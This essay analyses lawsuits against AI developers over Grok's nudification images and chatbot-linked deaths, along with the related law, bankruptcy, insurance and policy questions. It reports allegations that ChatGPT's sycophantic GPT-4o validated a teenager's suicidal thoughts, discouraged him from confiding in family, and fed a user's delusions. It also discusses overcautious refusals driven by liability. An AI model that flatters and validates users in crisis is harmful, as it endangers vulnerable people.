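| 2 October | An appeals court puts Minnesota's law on hold | No reported change |

Both January restrictions came before St. Clair's suit and the class action, so those suits can't have caused them. The company may have expected to be sued, but the bans and investigations were more immediate threats. The restrictions were also incomplete. Baldocchi notes that the Associated Press found that a free account in California could still make such images after the announcement. Limiting the tool to subscribers kept the feature available and could make money from it. Lieff Cabraser alleges that xAI later advertised Grok's "Spicy Mode" as a premium benefit.

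There is no public sign that any of the damages suits led xAI to add a safeguard. They still might, since most have not moved past disputes over whether plaintiffs can sue anonymously and which court should hear the case.

xAI told the court that it had responded to Minnesota's law by disabling nudification for users in the state, and that it was now blocking or restricting over 10% more image-editing requests there (Ticong, 2026, *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*). The law lets victims sue, but it also lets the attorney general seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful use. At that rate, 1,000 images could cost $500 million. This penalty was probably a bigger threat than victims' lawsuits, because the attorney general doesn't have to wait for victims to learn what happened to them.

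If xAI could do this for one state, it could probably do it for all of them. This could help the plaintiffs in California, who have to show that a safer design was feasible. But federal rules of evidence generally stop plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove that a product was defective, because otherwise companies might be afraid to make them. A judge can still allow the evidence if the company disputes that the safeguard was possible.

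### The free-speech objection

xAI sued Minnesota on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. Frank (2026), in *Order*, refused to block it on 31 July because the company had waited nearly three months, which suggested that it was in no immediate danger. On 4 September the same judge, Donovan Frank, refused again. He wrote that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State," according to Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). But he didn't decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, and he called the constitutional issues complex, MPR News (2026) reported. The US Justice Department had taken xAI's side. After the appeals court put the law on hold on 2 October, victims may still be able to sue, because xAI's case names only the attorney general. Few lawyers would take such a case now.

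xAI's main argument is that the law covers too much. The company contends that it would reach pictures of shirtless men, harmless swimwear and satire, such as an image it submitted of the politicians J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers, according to Gizmodo. It also objects that a developer can be liable for what a user does even when it has safeguards in place.

Minnesota responds in its brief that because xAI is challenging the whole law before anyone has enforced it, xAI must show that the law's unconstitutional applications outweigh its legitimate ones. The state says xAI effectively concedes that many applications are legitimate. It also argues that the speech at stake belongs to users, and that xAI's own losses are financial and small because the company can adjust its tool.

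Courts have accepted narrower laws of this kind. In 2020 Minnesota's supreme court upheld a statute against sharing private sexual images without consent. In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated images of child abuse that involved no real child. The challenge did not cover the part of the law about altered pictures of real children, which remained in force.

xAI's objection has some force because Minnesota's law has no exception for consent. A woman who used an app to undress her own photograph would put its owner in breach. The law does require the image to be realistic enough that a reasonable person would think the body part belonged to the person shown, which excludes cartoons but perhaps not the sumo wrestlers. California's law exempts pictures made with written consent, along with commentary and works of political or newsworthy value. Minnesota could copy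 those exceptions and still cover Kelley, who consented to nothing and whose pictures were not commentary on anything.

The complaint about safeguards is about strict liability. Minnesota's law forbids a company to "allow" nudification and gives no defence to one that tried hard to prevent it. A developer with a good filter would be liable if a determined user got around it, and might respond by refusing to edit any photograph of a person. A negligence standard would reduce this overblocking, but victims would need expensive expert evidence about how good the filter was. Private suits don't avoid the problem, because the First Amendment limits damages awards as well as fines.

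### Apps with no one to collect from

xAI at least has an address and money. The makers of dedicated nudification apps often have neither, as far as a court can tell. The company behind ClothOff, which a New Jersey teenager is suing, is registered in the British Virgin Islands, and reporters have traced its operators to Belarus. A case can't properly begin until the plaintiff has served the defendant with the papers, and that can take months when she has to do it abroad.

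If the defendant is served with the lawsuit and ignores it, the victim can win a default judgment, but she may struggle to collect the money. In 2023 a Texas jury awarded a woman $1.2 billion against a former boyfriend who had posted real intimate pictures of her and did not appear at the trial. Her lawyer did not expect her to recover it. There seem to be no public reports of a victim collecting a judgment from a nudification app.

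Government lawyers have done somewhat better than private plaintiffs. In 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of 16 sexual deepfake sites that had together drawn 200 million visits in six months. In June 2025 one operator, Briver, agreed to pay $100,000 in penalties, none of which went to victims. By then about ten of the sites had gone offline or blocked Californians. The same month, Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind the CrushAI apps to stop it from advertising on Meta's sites.

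California's AB 621 gives victims another option when they can't find the owner of a deepfake pornography service. A victim or prosecutor can send evidence to any business that keeps the service running, such as its web host or payment processor. The notice must name the service and describe what the business supplies to it. If the business hasn't cut the service off within 30 days, a court will presume that it is knowingly helping. These businesses usually have assets, and most would drop a small customer rather than risk $250,000 over a single picture.

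The same rule could reach an AI developer. If an app whose main purpose is undressing people in images sends its requests to a company's servers, as Lieff Cabraser alleges some apps did with Grok, the victim could notify that company without finding out who owns the app. This is probably the law's most useful feature, and she would only need to send an email. Notifying the developer wouldn't stop an app that runs a free model on its own machines, though the app's host and payment processor would still have to respond.

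### The case for suing the developer

In *Deepfake Liability*, Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026) argue that the companies that build the models should be liable. They reason that users are hard to identify and usually judgment-proof, while Section 230 protects the platforms where the pictures spread. Developers profit from the models, know about the harm and can prevent much of it. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues think this approach needs no new statute because courts can treat a missing safeguard as an ordinary design defect.

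Under their proposal, a developer would have to make sure that its product doesn't allow the "easy, anonymous, and untraceable" creation of sexual deepfakes of identifiable people. Engineers would get more guidance from that rule than from most verdicts. A company could refuse to generate sexual images of real people, or make each image traceable to the account that requested it. Traceability alone would not have made it impossible for Kelley's friend to create the images, but it might have deterred him. It would also help victims find out who made the pictures, which more than half of them don't know, according to testimony cited in Minnesota's brief.

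Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues also want courts to be able to take away the developer's profits, which AB 621 already allows. Victims would then not have to put a dollar value on their humiliation. But taking profits is a weak deterrent when few victims sue. Suppose a company makes $5 million in subscription profits by leaving out a filter. If it expected to hand over that money every time, it would gain nothing, but if it expected to do so only one time in ten, it would still come out $4.5 million ahead on average, before legal costs.

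The paper's argument that Section 230 doesn't protect developers is plausible, but it is stated more firmly than the courts have stated it so far. The paper also claims that nobody had properly considered suing developers before. Judges may settle the question before scholars do, because St. Clair and the class-action plaintiffs made much the same argument in January.

The proposal fits xAI better than it fits the makers of open-source models, who can't trace what people make with a downloaded copy. A court could still reasonably ask whether such a company removed sexual images from its training data and tested the model before release. If liability led the large developers to stop releasing image models, the nudification apps could keep using for years the ones already in circulation.

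## Lawsuits over chatbot injuries, and what developers changed

Families suing over chatbots have advantages that most deepfake victims lack. They know which product was involved, they often have the transcripts, and a death is a big enough loss for a lawyer to work for a share of the winnings. The hard part is proving that the chatbot caused the death. As of early December 2026, no jury seems to have decided such a case. The first company that an American family sued over a chatbot death is now bankrupt.

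### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with bots on Character.AI, an app where people chat with fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. She also named the company's two founders and Google, which had rehired both men shortly before in a deal worth $2.7 billion to Character.AI (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

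The company asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the bots' words were speech that users had a right to receive, and that product law didn't cover the app because it was a service. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway rejected most of these arguments. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), she treated the app as a product for these claims because Garcia complained about specific design features. Conway also kept Google in the case, on the theory that it had supplied part of the technology and helped the app's makers.

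In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended chats. In January 2026 news broke that the defendants, including Google, were settling with Garcia and other families on confidential terms. Garcia's trial had been due that November. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a joint statement in which the families' law firm praised Character.AI's "innovative and decisive steps" on teenagers' safety.

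On 12 October 2026 the company filed for Chapter 11, a kind of American bankruptcy in which a business keeps running while a court supervises its debts. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The accounts suggest that operations were the main problem. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), relying on 404 Media's report of the chief executive's declaration, puts spending on computing at $56.1 million for the first eight months of 2026, or $7 million a month. Revenue had never passed $5.3 million a month. The company would have lost money even if nobody had sued it, though the suits may have deterred investors who would otherwise have covered the losses.

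### What bankruptcy leaves for other claimants

When a company files for bankruptcy, lawsuits against it automatically stop. Anyone with an unresolved claim has to submit it to the bankruptcy court and wait alongside the company's other creditors. Secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid first, and punitive damages are usually paid last.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.ai's app with a bid of over $32 million, according to the developer's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney bid $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the developer's intellectual property. The court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December. In its *Chapter 11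 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the developer proposes selling the assets "free and clear" of claims, so the new owner would generally owe nothing to people whom the app harmed before the sale.

By a rough calculation, around $22 million could be left for creditors. The two bids include about $45 million in cash, but the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August and could use up some $22 million between the filing and the end of December, when it expects to close the sales. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million, so creditors would get at most 44 cents on the dollar before lawyers' bills. If injured users added $100 million in claims, everyone's share would fall to about 15 cents. The real figures will differ, because some debts may have priority and insurance may pay some of the injury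 claims.

The families who settled in January are probably safer. A bankruptcy court can take back some payments a company made in the 90 days before it filed, which here means after mid-July. Families paid in the spring should be able to keep the money, but any family still owed instalments by Character.AI would join the company's other creditors.

Google matters as a co-defendant because it can pay. Bankruptcy's halt on lawsuits doesn't ordinarily cover a co-defendant that isn't bankrupt, and in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in the Purdue Pharma opioid case that a bankruptcy plan can't cancel claims against outsiders without the claimants' consent. How much Google would owe depends on the state. Florida has mostly abolished joint and several liability, so a Florida family could collect from Google only the portion of damages that matches Google's share of the blame.

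The case may also change how large companies treat start-ups. A company that wants to license a start-up's technology and hire its founders now has a reason to check the start-up's safety record first. It could instead decide, as the suppliers of implant materials did, that the business isn't worth the risk.

### The suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their law firm, Edelson (2026), calls it the first wrongful-death suit against the company. They allege that ChatGPT validated Adam's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Calvert, the company replied that Adam had earlier problems and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to crisis lines and people he trusted.

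Fortune (2025) reported that seven more suits followed in November, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

In February 2026 a California court brought twelve cases together in San Francisco as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. One judge handles their shared pretrial work, but each family keeps its own claim. By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). At the start of December there were 33 (Focal News, 2026, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*).

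The newest plaintiffs include Charbel Habib, a civil engineer in Lebanon whose 15-year-old son, Mathias, died in April 2026. Lebanese police examined the boy's devices but told the family nothing for three months. Most families in that position would never find an American lawyer. The Habibs allege that ChatGPT drew Mathias into bleak philosophical conversations. Habib said the words "eudaimonia" (Greek for a flourishing life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

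Other plaintiffs never used ChatGPT. In February 2026 a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had earlier flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but hadn't told the police, and families filed seven suits in April, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Suits filed in September allege that public-relations officials overrode the safety team's recommendation to alert the authorities, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI disputes this account. Discovery could settle who is right, and if the families are, a jury could see OpenAI's internal messages about the decision.

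In a similar case over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In a more familiar kind of claim, the parents of a woman with epilepsy say ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

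The quickest result came from a request for a court order. In April 2026 a woman said that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fed his delusions. Within about a week a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order mainly stopped the company from restoring it.

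State governments are suing too. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but largely identical complaints. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety and collecting children's data without proper consent. A state can win on the false safety claims without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death, which makes these cases easier than the families'.

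Private plaintiffs filed five suits that same week: Habib's, three by people who say ChatGPT harmed them, and a proposed class action over children's data. When a company faces this many suits at once, neither it nor anyone else can easily attribute a later safeguard to any one of them.

There seem to be no reports of a firm trial date in the coordinated cases. Swift expects the litigation to stretch over years.

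### Who pays for the suits

Most of the families' lawyers work on contingency fees. The Social Media Victims Law Center, a Seattle firm that began by suing social networks, represented Garcia and brought the seven November suits. Edelson says it represents more families in AI harm cases than any other firm. It also worked on the $1.5 billion Anthropic settlement, and fees from one case can finance the next. Calvert says many firms now advertise for AI suicide cases, which probably raises the claim rate more than any fee statute has.

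Tech Justice Law, a nonprofit, works with these firms. In October it filed Habib's case with the Social Media Victims Law Center and two other cases with McKool Smith, a large trial firm, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). A nonprofit can want a ruling or a design change as well as the fee. Tech Justice Law says the suit over the death of 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey, one of the November cases, seeks a court order as well as damages.

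Coordination provides some of the benefit of a class action because the cases can share costs. If the evidence about how OpenAI built and tested GPT-4o cost $2 million to assemble, and a family had a 20% chance of winning, a lawyer with a single case and a one-third fee would need an award of $30 million to break even. If 33 cases shared the cost, each would need an award of only about $900,000, plus enough to cover the cost of proving what happened to that one person. An award of that size is realistic for a death, so these suits can cover their costs without punitive damages.

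### Is a chatbot a product?

OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service. If a court agreed, strict liability would generally not apply, and families would have to prove negligence. Judges have disagreed about how to classify social media. One California court found Facebook to be more like a service, while the federal judge handling teenagers' claims against several platforms considered each feature separately. The court in *Garcia* took a similar approach. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) predicts that courts will keep asking whether a particular feature resembles something that product law already covers, such as a warning or a default setting.

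Calvert thinks free speech may turn out to be the bigger issue. He believes the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words. If it does, even most negligence claims would fail, because plaintiffs would have to show something close to deliberate incitement. At an early stage of the case, Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the words are protected, and because the case settled, no appeals court will review her reasoning in it. Section 230 is a third possible defence, but nobody knows whether it covers a chatbot's own answers.

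Proving a design defect will also be difficult, because plaintiffs usually have to point to a better design and no programmer wrote the sentences that ChatGPT sent to Adam Raine. National Law Review quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on how little developers understand about why a model produces particular words. But a company can change how a model behaves without understanding every sentence it writes, which weakens this objection. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic and withdrew it within days after users complained.

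A California statute in force since January 2026 also bars developers from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

### What the two companies changed

| Date | Change | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI adds crisis-line pop-ups and a reminder after an hour of use | Garcia sues the same week |
| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers and promises parental controls | Two Texas families sue days earlier, and Texas opens an investigation |
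| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws the sycophantic GPT-4o update | Complaints from users, but no injury suit |
| September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls, which it had announced on 2 September | The Raines sue on 26 August, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opens an inquiry on 11 September |
| October 2025 | OpenAI updates ChatGPT's handling of users in distress | The Raine suit, the FTC inquiry, a Senate hearing, and a warning from the attorneys general of California and Delaware |
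| October 2025 | Character.AI announces its ban on open-ended chats for under-18s | New family suits, the FTC inquiry, a new California law, and a Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors |
| January 2026 | OpenAI starts estimating users' ages | The November suits, and California's law taking effect |
| February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | The coordinated suits, and a fall in the number of people choosing the model |
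| February 2026 | OpenAI promises to report more threatening users to the police | The Tumbler Ridge shooting and pressure from Canadian ministers, two months before the first suits |

The evidence that a suit changed a developer's product is strongest for Raine. The day the parents sued, OpenAI published a post admitting that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. A week later, before the FTC had opened its inquiry, it announced parental controls. State attorneys general had already written to AI companies about children's safety, but the details and timing of OpenAI's actions suggest it was responding to the Raines. Character.AI probably had its October 2024 changes ready before Garcia filed, though they look like a response to her suit.

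The ban on open-ended chats is the most drastic change in the table and the hardest to attribute to any one cause. It came a year after Garcia sued and five months after Conway let her claims proceed. In the seven weeks before the announcement, the company faced the FTC, new lawsuits, California's new law and, on the last day, the Senate bill. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. If the prospect of damages had been enough on its own, the ban would probably have come sooner, perhaps soon after Conway's ruling.

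But the private suits contributed a lot to the other pressures. Garcia and Matthew Raine both testified at the Senate hearing, Garcia campaigned for California's law, and reporters learned about the transcripts largely from the complaints. The lawsuits gave politicians a story and supporting evidence. The families deserve some credit for what the politicians then did, though nobody can say how much.

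Payments to families explain little of this directly. Character.AI made every change in the table before it settled, and OpenAI has reported no payment to any family. The companies were reacting to publicity or to what they expected to pay, and the police-reporting change shows that publicity and political pressure can be enough to prompt a change.

### What a confidential settlement hides

The January settlements may have been good for the families, who avoided a trial about their children's last months. But other developers learned much less from them than they would have from a verdict, because outsiders don't know even roughly how much Garcia received. Suppose a company is deciding whether to spend $50 million on checking users' ages and expects 20 serious injury claims without the checks. If such claims settle for $500,000 each, it would pay $10 million and might skip the checks. If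 they settle for $20 million each, it would pay $400 million and should build them.

Settling also ended the discovery that would have shown what Character.AI and Google knew, and left the legal questions unresolved. Engineers at other companies can't learn which features the families' experts thought most dangerous.

The settlements are only partly secret. The Social Media Victims Law Center knows how much Character.AI's cases settled for and is now suing OpenAI, so its demands will reflect that amount. Google also knows, as do any insurers that contributed. A Florida law voids agreements to conceal a public hazard, but it protects information about the danger, not the size of the payment. Smaller developers that haven't yet been sued probably learn the least, and their safeguards may need the most work.

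### California's SB 243 and the AI LEAD Act

California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs through humanlike conversation. It excludes bots that companies use only for things like customer service. Since January 2026 an operator has had to:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
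- keep and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal users, including referrals to crisis services;
- remind users it knows to be minors, every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human;
- take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit images from those minors.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, and reasonable legal fees. In a suit over a death, the $1,000 is irrelevant and the fees add only modestly to what the family can recover. The law helps the family more by setting a standard, because a company without a suicide procedure would struggle to argue that it took reasonable care.

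The fixed sum is too low for anyone with a small injury to sue alone. If a suit cost $100,000, a plaintiff claiming $1,000 with one-way fee shifting would need a 99% chance of winning. A class action changes that, since 500,000 teenagers who never got their reminders could together claim $500 million. They would still have to show that the missing reminders injured them, which would be a different question for each teenager. I see little sign so far that plaintiffs rely mainly on the statute.

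The AI LEAD Act would go much further. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products, ending the argument over whether they are products or services, and let people sue developers in federal court over defective design or inadequate warnings. It would also void contract terms that waive those rights. Foreign developers would have to appoint someone in the United States to receive court papers, which could save victims of apps like ClothOff months. The bill doesn't seem to have reached a vote, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January.

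### A suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

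California's main unfair-competition statute lets private plaintiffs obtain injunctions and the return of money, but no damages, so a contingency lawyer would earn nothing from a win. But another California law lets a judge make the loser pay the legal fees of a plaintiff who enforces an important right and brings a significant benefit to the public. If the nonprofits' lawyers worked 5,000 hours at $800 an hour, they could recover $4 million, and a judge could increase that sum to reflect the risk they took. If the nonprofits lost, they would normally owe only minor court costs. This one-way fee shifting for public-interest plaintiffs is much like the exemption that Alaska abolished.

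In California, the plaintiffs can recover fees even without a judgment if the company changes its conduct voluntarily. A judge can award the fees if the suit had merit, was a substantial factor in the change, and followed a reasonable attempt to settle. The judge would therefore have to rule on whether a lawsuit caused a safeguard, which the table above can't show. Federal courts generally don't award fees on this basis.

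A complete halt seems very unlikely. Private plaintiffs under the statute must have lost money or property themselves. In 2023 the state's supreme court let a doctors' association meet that test by showing it had spent staff time fighting an insurer's policy, which may help the nonprofits. But a judge would also have to decide that building advanced AI is an unfair practice, and most judges would leave a question that large to legislators. An order about how a company tests a model before release seems more plausible.

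### Insurers back away

A developer's insurer may pay for much of what a court awards, so the terms of the policy affect deterrence. In 2025 three large insurers, AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley, asked American regulators to let them exclude claims involving AI, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. In January 2026 optional exclusions for generative AI took effect in the standard wording that many American insurers use. Armilla, a specialist backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, instead began selling cover for AI tools that malfunction. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks in 2025, an amount that a few large verdicts could use up.

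When insurers exclude AI risks, a rich developer has to pay any damages itself, which gives it more reason to be careful. But a start-up without insurance is more likely to be unable to pay a judgment, so its victims may get little. An insurer that covers AI can also require safety tests before it sells a policy, and this check is lost if every insurer excludes the risk.

California and New York don't let a company insure against punitive damages for its own misconduct, but many other states do. Large companies sometimes avoid the ban by buying policies from insurers in Bermuda. Where the ban holds, the company pays the punitive damages itself, as the economic models assume. But the ban also gives the company a strong reason to settle before trial, likely in another confidential deal, because an insurer can pay a settlement but not the punitive part of a verdict.

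### The case against more liability

Critics of these suits have four main complaints, and the first is cost. Chatbot cases could be as wasteful as the asbestos suits, because each one needs its own inquiry into why a person died. Coordinating the cases reduces the costs they share. The best reply to the complaint about the remaining costs is that the families have no cheaper option, since no agency compensates them.

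The slowness of lawsuits is a stronger objection to them as a way to compensate people than as a way to make chatbots safer. Garcia waited 15 months for a settlement, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT before any jury could hear a case about it, but the companies announced their first safeguards within days or weeks of being sued.

Greater liability may hurt small developers most. Chambers notes that a defendant can win on the law and still go through expensive discovery about its design decisions and internal tests. Google could easily pay for a $3 million defence, but the same bill could put a start-up out of business, which could leave the market to companies that can afford lawyers. Legislators could cap damages or legal costs for small firms. I would be wary of exempting them altogether, because Character.AI was small by the standards of its industry, and families sued it before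 they sued OpenAI.

The most serious objection is that liability could lead developers to turn away people whom a chatbot helps. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, have conversations that show signs of suicidal planning. If one bad conversation can cost millions and a refusal costs nothing, a cautious developer will send them all a hotline number and end the chat. Some of those people might have been better off talking, but they won't sue over being turned away. Character.AI's ban may also have hurt lonely teenagers who used its chatbots harmlessly.

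Courts could reduce this problem by judging how a company designed its product, such as whether it ignored warnings that safeguards failed in long conversations, rather than whether each answer was the best one. A legislature could also protect developers that follow standards written by clinicians. Neither change would eliminate the problem, and researchers don't yet know how many suicides chatbots prevent or contribute to.
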